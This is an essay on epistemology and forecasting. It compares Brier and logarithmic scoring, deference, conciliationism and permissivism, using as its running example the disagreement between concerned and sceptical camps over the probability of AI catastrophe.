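Bickel (2007) points out in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the Brier and logarithmic scores always rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes-or-no question. The two scores can still differ in how much better they rate one forecaster than another. The logarithmic penalties below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

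| Credence | Penalty if catastrophe comes | Penalty if it doesn't | Concerned camp expects | Sceptical camp expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0.225 |
| 0.12% | 6.725 | 0.0012 | 1.346 | 0.009 |

Each camp still expects to be more accurate, but the concerned camp expects to win by about 0.85 nats and the sceptics by only 0.22. The margins differ because the logarithmic score compares credences by their ratio. The concerned camp's credence in catastrophe is 167 times the sceptics', so if catastrophe comes it wins by ln 167, or about 5.12 nats. The sceptics' credence in no catastrophe is only 1.25 times the concerned camp's, so the most they can win by is 0.22 nats. The sceptics are almost certain of this small win, while the concerned camp gives its much larger win a 20% chance.

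Under the Brier score, someone with a credence of 10.06%, exactly halfway between the two camps, would expect them to do equally well. Each camp's expected margin is proportional to its distance from this point, so the margins are equal. Under the logarithmic score, the break-even point is about 4.2%, much closer to the sceptics' figure. The choice of rule can't change either camp's preference for its own figure, but it can change which camp a third party expects to be more accurate. Someone at 6% would favour the sceptics under the Brier score and the concerned camp under the logarithmic score.

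Bickel cites a 1971 proof by the statistician Leonard Savage that, for yes-or-no questions, only the quadratic rule gives both sides the same expected margin. The Brier score is a version of this rule. The economist Reinhard Selten later proposed requiring scoring rules to have this symmetry. A rule with this symmetry would suit a referee who wants to treat the camps alike.

The logarithmic score has a different attraction because it measures information. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* describes a forecaster's inaccuracy as the information they lack before learning the outcome. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Learning that a catastrophe had happened would give the concerned camp 2.3 bits and the sceptics 9.7.

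Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, treat the choice between the two rules as a value judgement about which differences in probability are important. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different, and the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. On the Brier score, the median concerned participant expects to beat the median sceptic by 0.0395 and the sceptic with the lowest estimate, 0.0001%, by 0.0400. On the logarithmic score, those margins are 0.85 and 2.26. Whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million can matter a great deal to a government, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. But that score also makes the comparison depend heavily on tiny probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate.

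### The midpoint

An outsider with no view of their own might take the midpoint of the two camps' estimates, 10.06%. Its Brier penalty is 0.8089 if catastrophe occurs and 0.0101 if it doesn't. The average of the two camps' penalties is 0.8188 in the first case and 0.0200 in the second, so the midpoint's penalty is 0.0099 lower than the average in both cases.

This is because the Brier penalty is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. A straight line between two points on the graph lies above the curve. The average of the camps' penalties is halfway along such a line, and the midpoint's penalty is on the curve directly below. If two credences miss the truth by a and b, the difference is

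(a² + b²)/2 − ((a + b)/2)² = ((a − b)/2)².

The camps' distances from the truth differ by 0.1988 in either outcome, so the midpoint's advantage is always 0.0994², or 0.0099.

Strict propriety alone doesn't guarantee this result. Under the asymmetric rule that Joyce builds by Gibbard's method, for example, credences of 60% and 100% in a falsehood receive penalties of 0.324 and 0.5, which average 0.412. The midpoint, 80%, receives a penalty of 0.448, which is worse than that average.

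Both camps can accept that the midpoint is sure to have a lower penalty than the average of their two penalties and still expect it to be less accurate than their own figure. This is because the average includes the rival's penalty, which each camp expects to be higher than its own. The concerned camp expects a penalty of 0.1600 for itself, 0.1699 for the midpoint and 0.1995 for the sceptics. The sceptics expect 0.0012 for themselves, 0.0111 for the midpoint and 0.0407 for the concerned camp. The midpoint is half as far from each camp's figure as the rival's figure is, so its expected disadvantage is a quarter as large.

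How useful this is to an outsider depends on what they would do otherwise. Someone who would have picked a camp by tossing a coin can expect the average of the two penalties, and the midpoint is sure to improve on that. Neyman and Roughgarden prove more generally that, for any continuous strictly proper scoring rule and any yes-or-no question, one probability gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random, and that improvement is the same whichever answer is correct.

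Under the Brier score, this figure is the ordinary average. Under the logarithmic score, the outsider has to use the geometric mean of the odds. The camps' odds against catastrophe are 4 to 1 and about 832 to 1, so the geometric mean is about 58 to 1, which is a 1.7% probability of catastrophe. This scores 0.095 nats better than the coin toss whether or not catastrophe comes. The midpoint also scores better than the coin toss under the logarithmic score, but by 1.87 nats if catastrophe comes and only 0.006 nats if it doesn't.

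Another way to give the camps equal weight leads to 10.06% under both rules. As Staffel explains, the philosopher Sarah Moss proposed that people who disagree should compromise on the credences with the highest expected accuracy, averaged across the people involved. If they share a strictly proper rule, this means averaging their credences. An outsider who is 50% confident that each camp has the right probability will also arrive at 10.06% by averaging. That outsider is immodest too, and will expect 10.06% to be more accurate than 1.7%, even though 1.7% has the larger guaranteed improvement under the logarithmic score.

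None of this obliges either camp to change its credence. A concerned participant wasn't going to choose between 20% and 0.12% by tossing a coin, so the midpoint's advantage over a coin toss gives them no reason to adopt it. By their own credences, moving to the midpoint would lower their expected accuracy by 0.0099. Moss's method gives both camps' expectations equal weight, but a person at 20% doesn't do that when estimating what is true. The camps might still agree to 10.06% for a joint report that needed a single number, even though neither would adopt it as its own credence.

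### One event, one score

Even scoring the forecasts in 2100 wouldn't settle which camp had the better probabilities. If no catastrophe has occurred by then, the outsider who started out 50% confident in each camp's figure should become only about 56% confident in the sceptics' figure, because the sceptics thought this outcome was 99.88% likely and the concerned camp thought it was 80% likely. The evidence would favour the sceptics by more than twenty to one only if fourteen independent risks, all given the same two probabilities, were avoided.

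A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, raising confidence in the concerned camp's figure to over 99%. But a catastrophe as severe as the one in the study's question might leave nobody alive to use that evidence.

Scoring forecasters only when disasters happen would be no fairer. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on forecasts of extreme events, warns that selecting cases by their outcome violates the assumptions of standard evaluation methods. If only catastrophes counted, the Brier penalty would always be (1 − q)², and even the sceptics would get their best score by forecasting 100%.

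Some critics think governments should ignore such numbers. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes them as speculation passed off as measurement. We can't use expected penalties to rebut this criticism, because each camp calculates them from the probabilities that the critics distrust.

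## Why immodesty does not forbid deferring to the other camp

The derivation of immodesty compares a person's credence with a named rival, which is a credence q given as a fixed number, such as the sceptics' 0.12%. A described rival is whatever number someone turns out to hold, such as "the probability the best forecaster will give tomorrow". That number may be higher if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A coherent person expects every named rival to be less accurate than their own credence, but they can expect a described rival to be far more accurate. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) includes this limit in its definition of a strictly proper rule, which covers only rivals that are "rigidly designated", meaning picked out by their actual numbers.

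### A forecaster who has not yet spoken

Suppose a concerned participant with a credence of 20% in catastrophe is about to hear from a forecaster. The participant thinks the forecaster will say "high" with probability 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if one isn't, and will otherwise say "low". The chance of "high" is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.24. Catastrophe accounts for 0.16 of that, so Bayes' rule gives a credence of 2/3 after "high". The chance of "low" is 0.76, of which catastrophe accounts for 0.04, so the credence after "low" is 1/19, or about 5.3%. Suppose the forecaster will also hold these credences.

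| What happens | Participant's probability | Brier penalty for 20% | Forecaster's Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, and she says "high" | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.111 |
| Catastrophe, and she says "low" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.898 |
| No catastrophe, and she says "high" | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.444 |
| No catastrophe, and she says "low" | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.160 | 0.091 |

The participant expects the forecaster to be much more accurate than the participant is, but would expect either of her two possible credences, if fixed in advance, to be less accurate than the participant's own. The expected penalty is 0.378 for 2/3 and 0.182 for 1/19, compared with 0.16 for the participant's credence. The forecaster does better than either fixed credence because she tends to give the higher figure when a catastrophe is coming and the lower one when it isn't. If she gave the higher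 figure just as often but at random, her expected penalty would be 0.229, and the participant would do better to ignore her.

The expected gain from listening, about 0.069, equals the average squared distance the participant's credence will move. So a source that is unlikely to change the participant's mind much is worth little, however reliable it is.

Once the forecaster speaks, the participant adopts her figure and is immodest about it instead of their old credence. After she says "high", they expect a penalty of 0.222 for their new credence of 2/3 and 0.440 for their old credence of 20%. They were also immodest before she spoke, because they didn't expect any particular number to beat 20%.

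### The value of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good published a general result of this kind in 1967. Someone facing a decision can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first, provided they will update by the standard rule and then choose what seems best. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, they can still do what they would have done without it, and they will do something else only if it now has a higher expected value. In *Evidence*, Dorst calls it a platitude that evidence makes people's beliefs more accurate and their decisions wiser.

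For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard that is sure to prevent it costs 30. At 20%, going without the safeguard has an expected cost of 20, so the participant doesn't buy it. If they wait for the forecaster, they will buy it after "high", when going without would have an expected cost of 67, and go without it after "low", when the expected cost is about 5. Waiting therefore lowers the overall expected cost from 20 to 11.2. If the safeguard cost 70, neither forecast would make it worth buying, and waiting would leave the expected cost at 20.

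The same reasoning applies to accuracy if the decision is which credence to hold and the loss is the Brier penalty. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, calls a plan a "credal gamble" if the credence it leads to depends on the facts. The most accurate gamble would be to adopt a credence of 100% if a catastrophe is coming and 0% if it isn't, but nobody can follow that plan without already knowing the answer. Greaves and Wallace, as Carr explains, considered only plans that depend on the evidence a person will receive. They proved that updating by the standard rule has the highest expected accuracy of these plans.

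Good's result concerns expectations, so listening can still turn out badly. In the example, there is a 4% chance that the forecaster says "low" before a catastrophe. The result also assumes that getting evidence takes no time or effort, but it can take weeks of reading and argument.

### Total Trust

The participant in the example adopts the forecaster's exact credence. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) calls this treating someone as an expert. When Elga learns his local weather forecaster's credence in rain, he adopts it, whether it is 60% or any other figure. Few people deserve this much trust. Elga would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but would think her crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. The listener may also know something the forecaster doesn't. Someone who has secretly seeded the clouds should adopt the credence the forecaster would have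 if she knew about the seeding.

Dorst and colleagues propose a less demanding principle, Total Trust. One person totally trusts another if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the other person's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the first person's own estimate. In other words, if all they learn is that the other's estimate is at least t, their own estimate should be at least t too. Credences are included, because a credence in a claim is an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

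Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when a person would be content to let the other make any decision for them, rather than decide using their own present credences. They also prove that it holds exactly when the person expects the other's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure, provided the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as credences in single claims.

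Someone can expect a forecaster to have a better Brier score than their own without totally trusting her. Suppose the forecaster is overconfident. Her credence is 80% when she says "high", but hearing "high" would move the participant only to 2/3. Her expected penalty is 0.095, still far lower than the participant's 0.16. But if the safeguard costs 75, she would buy it after saying "high", even though it isn't worth the price at the participant's credence of 2/3. Letting her decide has an expected cost of 22, compared with 20 for never buying it. The participant should therefore take her forecasts into account without letting her make every decision.

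Total Trust leaves room for small corrections to a forecaster's figure. In *Local Trust*, a forecaster, Alice, always gives rain a probability of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Someone who starts at 40% would move to 75% on learning that Alice's figure is at least 75%, but only to 70% on learning that it is exactly 75%. This person would rather let Alice decide any bet about rain than decide before hearing her figure. They would do better still to hear it and then decide using their own revised credence. Trust can also be limited to one subject, so a concerned participant might rely on a superforecaster about elections but not about AI.

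### When the other camp has already spoken

By the end of the adversarial collaboration, each camp knew roughly what the other thought. Once a concerned participant knows that the sceptics' median is 0.12%, deferring to the median sceptic means adopting 0.12%, which the participant expects to be less accurate than 20%. This may look like a reason to ignore the sceptics.

But the calculation uses 20% to weight the outcomes, so it is only as good as that 20%. Suppose the participant in the forecaster example hears "low" and doesn't update. They can correctly calculate that 1/19 has an expected penalty of 0.182 and their own 20% has one of 0.16, but the calculation leaves out what they just heard. Immodesty applies to the credences people hold after weighing the other camp's opinion, so it isn't a reason to skip the weighing.

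How far a concerned participant should move depends on how much more likely the sceptics would be to give such a low figure if no catastrophe were coming than if one were. If they would be 2.25 times as likely, a credence of 20% should fall to 10%. For it to fall to 0.12%, they would have to be about 208 times as likely. If they would be equally likely to give that figure either way, the participant shouldn't move at all. A participant who has weighed the sceptics' opinion and decided that it carries little information can stay near 20% without making any mistake about immodesty, though they may have misjudged the sceptics.

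### Conciliationism and the symmetry argument

Dixon's *No Hope for Conciliationism* defines conciliationism as a family of views on which people must become less confident, or suspend belief, when they disagree with an acknowledged epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and capable as they are. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, defends a strong version, on which people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer. Modesty in this sense is a policy for responding to other people's opinions. Someone can follow it and still be immodest about the credence they end up with, in the sense that they expect it to be the most accurate.

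Gregory Lewis argues from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After sharing all their reasons, Adam still has a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows only their credences and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he settles on 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows, so they should do the same. Adam may find the shape of the leaves very persuasive, but his 0.8 already reflects that, so using it again to favour his own side would count it twice.

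The midpoint's guaranteed advantage under the Brier score only helped someone who would otherwise have picked a side by tossing a coin. The symmetry argument implies that Adam is in much the same position, because he has no independent reason to think he is the one who judged the tree correctly.

Adam could reply that he isn't an outsider, since he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Elga tests this reply with two friends who judge a series of horse races. Each initially thinks the other is equally good at it. Suppose one friend is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After a hundred independent disagreements, that friend should be more than 99.99% confident of having been right in most of them, and so of being the better judge. Yet nobody has told either friend the result of any race. Elga thinks it is absurd to gain evidence this way that you are the better judge,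 even if you really are.

The same objection applies to any use of immodesty to dismiss a peer. If a concerned participant with a credence of 20% concluded that the sceptics reason badly merely because their 0.12% looks inaccurate by that credence, the participant would be using the disputed credence to decide whom to trust.

Elga's version of conciliationism, the equal weight view, doesn't always require people to split the difference. A person should ask how likely they would have thought they were to be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement, before they worked through the disputed question. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably think the other made the mistake, because before doing the sum they would have expected the other to be wrong if the other's answer seemed absurd.

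Critics also call conciliationism spineless. Capable people disagree about most difficult questions in politics, philosophy and science, so giving their views equal weight seems to leave hardly anyone with firm opinions. With 99 peers, a person's own careful judgement would count for one part in a hundred. Some philosophers would let people give their own judgement extra weight. On another view, which Elga finds in the work of Thomas Kelly, whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stand firm. This is the right advice for the person who is right, but two people who disagree may both feel sure they assessed the evidence correctly, and at most one of them did.

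Symmetry also doesn't determine where the middle is. The choice of method hardly matters for Adam and Beatrice, because averaging their credences gives 0.60 and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.62. But it matters for the two AI camps, where the same methods give 10.06% and 1.7%.

Deferring can also cause the same opinion to be counted twice. If Beatrice moves to 0.6 and a third peer, Charlie, starts at 0.4, averaging the three stated figures gives 0.6. The average of their independent judgements is 0.53. The stated average is higher because Beatrice's new figure already includes part of Adam's opinion. Gregory Lewis therefore suggests that people distinguish the credence they reach by their own lights from the one they hold after considering everyone else's, and usually report the first. If a forecasting study asks for only one number, readers can't tell whether its participants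 have already deferred to each other.

All of this applies only if the camps are peers, or close to it. They disagree about so many related matters that it may be hard to find a neutral way to judge each other's reliability.

### Rules that recommend their own rejection

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to become less confident in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the problem with a believer called Sam. Suppose Sam has a credence of 20% in AI catastrophe and learns that one group of peers thinks a catastrophe much less likely, while a second group thinks people should stand firm when they disagree. Conciliationism requires Sam to lower the 20%, but also to doubt conciliationism, which removes much of the reason for lowering the 20%. If Sam stops conciliating altogether, the second group's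 disagreement no longer matters, so Sam can believe in conciliationism again and the cycle restarts. Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that the equal weight view gives incoherent advice in a wide range of cases to anyone whose credence in it is below 1.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, accepts that conciliationism is incoherent if it applies to everything, and so proposes conciliating on other subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. To show that this exception isn't arbitrary, Elga returns to David Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines. A magazine can always rank itself first without bending its standards, because it can't consistently present its recommendations as good while calling a magazine with contrary recommendations superior. Likewise, someone who follows a rule for handling disagreement can't consistently follow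 its advice to adopt a different rule.

But a bad rule can also recommend itself, as "never change your mind" does. The case for conciliationism therefore has to rest on examples like the horse races, and these seem to apply just as well to two philosophers who disagree about how to respond to disagreement. If neither friend may assume that they are the better judge of horses, it is hard to see why a conciliationist may assume that they are the better judge of conciliationism. Elga's answer explains why the exception is necessary, but not why a peer's opinion on this one subject should carry no weight.

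The encyclopedia also describes a different solution from David Christensen. Sam can rationally doubt conciliationism and still be required to follow it, because the rule concerns how to respond to disagreement and doesn't tell people to follow whichever rule they currently think best. This stops the cycle but leaves Sam with a credence that Sam suspects is irrational. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), Christensen adds that if self-undermining refutes conciliationism, it also refutes many other views on which evidence of one's own errors should matter. Dixon concludes instead that conciliationists should give up the view. Gregory Lewis accepts an exception like Elga's but admits that it is inelegant.

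Elga's exception doesn't protect either camp's figure, because whether AI will cause a catastrophe isn't a question about how to handle disagreement. It probably doesn't protect a sceptic's distrust of long theoretical arguments either. The camps' dispute over how much weight such arguments deserve is partly about method, but the exception is for a person's most basic methods, and this distrust looks more like a conclusion reached by using them.

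### A drug that nobody can notice

Disagreement is only one way to get evidence that one's reasoning has gone wrong. In an example of Carr's, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in some claim when a reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug called agnosticillin. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and nobody can detect it by introspection. In fact, Jane didn't take any and is perfectly rational. Carr thinks she should still be unsure whether 0.5 is the rational credence for her.

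Jane has no more reason to think her credence of 0.5 too high than too low, so she has no reason to change it. Suppose she thinks her evidence is equally likely to support a credence of 0.3 or 0.7, and would adopt either if she learned it was the right one. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 for her own credence and only 0.21 for "whatever I would think if I were sober". But the sober Jane is a described rival, and Jane doesn't know which of the two numbers that rival's credence is. She expects a penalty of 0.29 for each number as a named rival, so she can doubt her own rationality and still be immodest.

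Other evidence of malfunction does call for a change. The encyclopedia describes a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.99 in whichever answer is correct. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair a pilot's reasoning without the pilot noticing. At that altitude, pilots reach the correct conclusion in such calculations only half the time. If they all kept a credence of 0.99 in their conclusions, their average Brier penalty would be 0.49, while a credence of 0.5 would give them 0.25. A pilot who wanted to be accurate, and couldn't tell whether her own conclusion was correct, would choose 0.5.

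Aisha had reasoned correctly, so she loses accuracy by following this advice. According to the encyclopedia, Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have both argued that evidence of this kind predictably misleads people who reasoned well. Some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, conclude that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her confidence is rational. But it is hard to accept that she could then fly passengers over the Pacific. A policy of staying confident helps pilots who are thinking clearly but is disastrous for those who aren't, and pilots in both groups feel equally clear-headed.

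If people should average the credences that might be rational, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one, a little self-doubt should change a sceptic's credence by a much larger factor than a concerned participant's. Suppose a concerned participant sees a 10% chance that they have misread the evidence and that it supports 0.12%. Their credence should fall from 20% to about 18%. A sceptic who sees the same chance that the evidence supports 20% should rise from 0.12% to about 2.1%, more than seventeen times as high. A sceptic who has already allowed for such mistakes and still says 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that 20% is the rational figure.

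Carr mainly asks whether people who care only about accuracy can have these doubts at all. An ideal reasoner who knows how to measure accuracy could calculate which priors and updating plan are best, and would seem to have nothing left to doubt. Carr tries to make room for uncertainty about what one's evidence is. In an example adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, Jane looks at an unmarked clock that moves in one-minute steps. If it shows 4:21, she can tell only that it shows 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22, so a credence of 1/3 in each seems right. But each of the clock's 720 positions gives her a slightly different body of evidence. On the usual setup, the most accurate plan is therefore to become certain of 4:21 whenever she has the evidence that goes with 4:21. Jane can't follow this plan, because she doesn't know exactly which evidence she has.

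Carr tentatively proposes separating the evidence Jane actually responds to from the facts about what evidence she has in each possible situation. The best plan can then give 1/3 to each position, as it should. This slightly weakens immodesty. If accuracy depends only on the ordinary facts, two sets of credences that agree about those facts but differ in how they connect those facts to Jane's evidence will always get the same score, so Jane can no longer expect her own credences to be better than every alternative. Credences of 20% and 0.12% can't tie in this way, because whether AI causes a catastrophe is an ordinary fact.

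## Whether the rationality of both camps is evidence for either

A fact favours the concerned camp only if it is likelier when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't, and it favours the sceptics only if the reverse is true. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of catastrophe after learning the fact = odds before × (probability of the fact if a catastrophe is coming ÷ its probability if one isn't).

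If the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same. The fact can be evidence about the outcome without influencing it. *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity* (Levinstein 2015) gives the example of Jason, who watches the Bucks, a basketball team, only when they play a weak opponent. His watching doesn't help them win, but anyone who knows his habit and sees him watching should become more confident that they will. Similarly, a disaster in 2090 can't affect what anyone believed in 2023, but both could depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI.

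Whether the rationality of both camps is evidence for either camp's view depends on what "rational" means. It could mean that a camp's credences are coherent, that they are the only ones its evidence supports, or that they are among several that its evidence permits.

Credences of 20% and 0.12% can both be coherent. Whether the camps' credences are coherent depends on how carefully their members think, not on how dangerous AI is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their coherence favours neither camp. The same is true of immodesty, because under any strictly proper scoring rule a coherent camp expects its own credences to be the most accurate, whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

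Incoherence would be more informative, but only about the forecaster. If a sceptic thought a catastrophe more probable by 2050 than by 2100, at least one of the two figures would have to change. Readers might then trust the sceptic's other forecasts less, but they wouldn't know whether those forecasts were too high or too low.

### If the evidence supports only one credence

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence in a claim. If it is true and the camps have the same evidence, the concerned camp's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% can't both be rational. A participant in either camp who somehow learned for certain that the other camp's figure was rational would have to conclude that their own camp's figure was a mistake. At most one camp could learn this, because at most one of the figures is rational.

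The other possibility is that the camps' evidence differs. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's suggestion that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, but each has learned different things about people over a lifetime. The two AI camps read the same material but brought different experience, much of it in AI safety on one side and in forecasting on the other. If that experience counts as evidence, both camps could be rational even under uniqueness. Each would then have reason to take the other's figure seriously, as a clue to evidence it lacks.

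Schoenfield doubts that hidden evidence explains every reasonable disagreement. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Explaining this by differences in their evidence might require counting things like knowledge of the layout of grocery stores in Ohio as relevant evidence. It would then be hard to say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has visited more stores. Hidden evidence is a more plausible explanation for the AI camps' disagreement, since experience of which arguments have led to good forecasts is clearly relevant to a dispute about how far to trust long arguments.

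In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023), a published debate, Sophie Horowitz and Sinan Dogramaci defend uniqueness by arguing that the question of how likely something is, given the evidence, seems to have a single answer. A weather forecaster who announced both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers would make no sense. Permissivists, who deny uniqueness, can agree about the forecaster. On Schoenfield's version of permissivism, each reasonable way of weighing the evidence gives only one probability, though different ways can give different probabilities.

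The main difficulty for uniqueness is its precision. It implies that, for someone who has seen only black ravens, there is an exact number of sightings, perhaps 28, at which it first becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to derive unique credences from general principles, but Schoenfield regards the project as a failure. Without such principles, it is hard to say what would make 20% rational and 19% irrational. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists have a similar problem, because they must explain why some evidence permits several credences and other evidence only one.

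The argument from precision supports permitting both 19% and 20%, but not both 20% and 0.12%. A better argument for a wide range of credences starts from evidence that points in several directions. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes waiting for the result of the 2020 American presidential election. Experts on the uncounted districts expected Joe Biden to win, but several of their other predictions had proved wrong in the previous two days. There may be no single correct way to combine such facts. The AI camps likewise have to weigh conflicting precedents.

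### If the evidence permits several

Schoenfield argues that learning that a rival view is also rational gives no reason to move towards it. People's epistemic standards, formally their priors, determine what they conclude from each body of evidence, and people expect their own standards to lead them to accurate conclusions. A concerned participant can therefore grant that the sceptics' standards are just as rational but still expect them to be less accurate.

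Conciliationists would reply that the participant should set aside the disputed reasoning before judging who is likely to be right. Schoenfield distinguishes two versions of this demand. Under "rational independence", people should become much less confident if, setting that reasoning aside, they see a significant chance that their belief is irrational. "Truth independence" is the same principle with "false" in place of "irrational". The two principles usually give the same result. For example, someone who learns that their coffee may have contained a drug that ruins logical reasoning should worry that their answer to a logic problem is both irrational and false.

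They disagree when the evidence permits opposite conclusions. Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, considers the arguments about God and comes to believe, knowing that the same evidence permits disbelief. If he sets his reasoning aside, he has no reason to think that his belief is the true one. Truth independence would therefore require him to give up his belief, although nobody has drugged him or disagreed with him. No permissivist can accept the principle, because it would require this in every such case.

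Only rational independence remains, and it poses no problem for a concerned participant who thinks the evidence permits both camps' figures. It does explain why two friends should both lose confidence when they split a restaurant bill and get different answers. Arithmetic permits only one answer, so at least one of them has made a mistake.

Schoenfield acknowledges that only people who regard the opposing view as equally rational can use this defence. A concerned participant who thinks 0.12% is unreasonable has to defend that judgement in some other way. Simpson (2017) also argues, in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, that the appeal to standards fails to show that permitted beliefs aren't arbitrary.

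Even if it succeeds, the argument doesn't show that a rational opponent's opinion contains no information. Levinstein asks what a person would have to believe in order to ignore one. Alice and Bob are both rational and will receive the same evidence. Alice plans to update by the standard rule, hear Bob's credence and then keep her own, whatever his turns out to be. For any credence x that she might reach and any credence y that he might reach, her plan makes sense only if

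P(Bob is at y | Alice is at x, and the claim is true) = P(Bob is at y | Alice is at x, and the claim is false).

Once Alice knows her own credence, Bob's must fail the likelihood test every time. Levinstein compares this to a doctor who orders two tests for a disease. If the later test picks up everything the earlier one does and more, the doctor can ignore the earlier result. A source isn't redundant just because it is less reliable. Someone who has seen a poll of 5,000 voters can still learn from an independent poll of 500. But Alice must treat Bob's credence like the earlier test result, although he is as rational as she is and she has no evidence that she is better at finding the truth. If Bob stands firm too, he must treat her credence the same way.

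Levinstein illustrates the oddity with bets. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.6 in each of 500 independent claims, and Bob has 0.4. Alice is then about 99.9996% confident that more than half of the claims are true, while Bob's credence in this is about 0.0002%. Each would bet their savings on their own answer while admitting that taking the other side would be just as rational.

Modest differences about individual steps could similarly produce the gap between the AI camps. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires ten things to happen in sequence. Someone who gives each a probability of 85%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 20% for the whole sequence, while someone who gives each 51% arrives at about 0.12%. If the evidence permits both opinions about the individual steps, it could permit both totals.

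Levinstein concludes that Alice should move at least a little towards Bob, but doesn't claim that they must end up agreeing. There is no obvious way to define equal sensitivity to the truth, and no guarantee that two people who had it would agree.

Another of Levinstein's arguments threatens permissivism itself. Consider a novice who knows that their own credences aren't rational. It seems that the novice should defer to any view they learn is rational, once that view takes account of everything they know. Suppose they learn that the concerned view behind the 20% credence in catastrophe and the sceptical view behind the 0.12% credence are both rational. By this principle, they should adopt the credence that each view leads to when combined with this news. The novice can have only one credence in catastrophe, so both views must lead to the same one. If so, rational people could disagree only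 while they didn't know that they were all rational.

Levinstein suggests that permissivists could respond by letting people treat their own attraction to a starting point as evidence that it is accurate. The camps may do this only if they can think of themselves as lucky in their priors. Without some such reason, it is hard to see how a concerned participant could accept that the sceptics respond well to the evidence and still give their answer no weight.

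### Why rationality should matter to someone who wants accuracy

If the same evidence permits credences of both 20% and 0.12%, being rational doesn't seem to bring anyone very close to the truth. *Immoderately rational* (Horowitz, 2013) illustrates the problem with a company that offers, as a birthday present for your little brother, to alter his brain so that he will always believe what his evidence supports. This sounds like it would make him better off, and permissivists need to explain why.

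In *How permissive is rationality?*, Horowitz argues that extreme permissivists, who require little more than coherence, can say that rational credences are the ones that are most accurate by their own estimate. Defenders of uniqueness can say that the rational credence is the one with the highest expected accuracy according to the one perfectly rational view. Moderate permissivists, who think the evidence permits a range of credences and rules out everything else, have more difficulty giving such an account.

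Suppose rationality permits any credence in AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 30%. Under the Brier score, someone at 20% expects a credence of 31% to score 0.0121 worse than their own, and a credence of 0.12% to score 0.0395 worse. If they cared only about the accuracy of their brother's credence, they would rather he were at 31%, which is irrational, than at 0.12%, which is rational.

Pettigrew replies that moderate permissivists can still find something that all rational credences have in common. If the permitted range is 60% to 80%, for example, everyone within it expects 80% to be more accurate than 81%. In general, for every credence outside the range, there is one inside it that everyone with a rational credence expects to be more accurate. But Pettigrew concedes that this only postpones the question, since someone who doubts the value of rationality has no reason to care what rational people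 expect. The same objection applies to Horowitz's answer on behalf of uniqueness.

Pettigrew also suggests that rationality protects people from very large errors. For example, a rule that the Brier penalty on a claim must never exceed 0.36 would allow exactly the coherent credences from 40% to 60%. This works for moderate opinions but fits the AI camps badly. To allow the sceptics' 0.12%, the ceiling would have to rise to 0.9976, which alone would also allow every credence up to 99.88%, including near-certainty of catastrophe.

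Pettigrew's book-length reply concerns attitudes to risk. The philosopher William James held that people seek truth and avoid error, and may reasonably give these goals different weights. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, shows that different weights don't produce different rational credences if they only affect which strictly proper scoring rule people use. Under any such rule, someone with a credence of 20% still expects that credence to score best.

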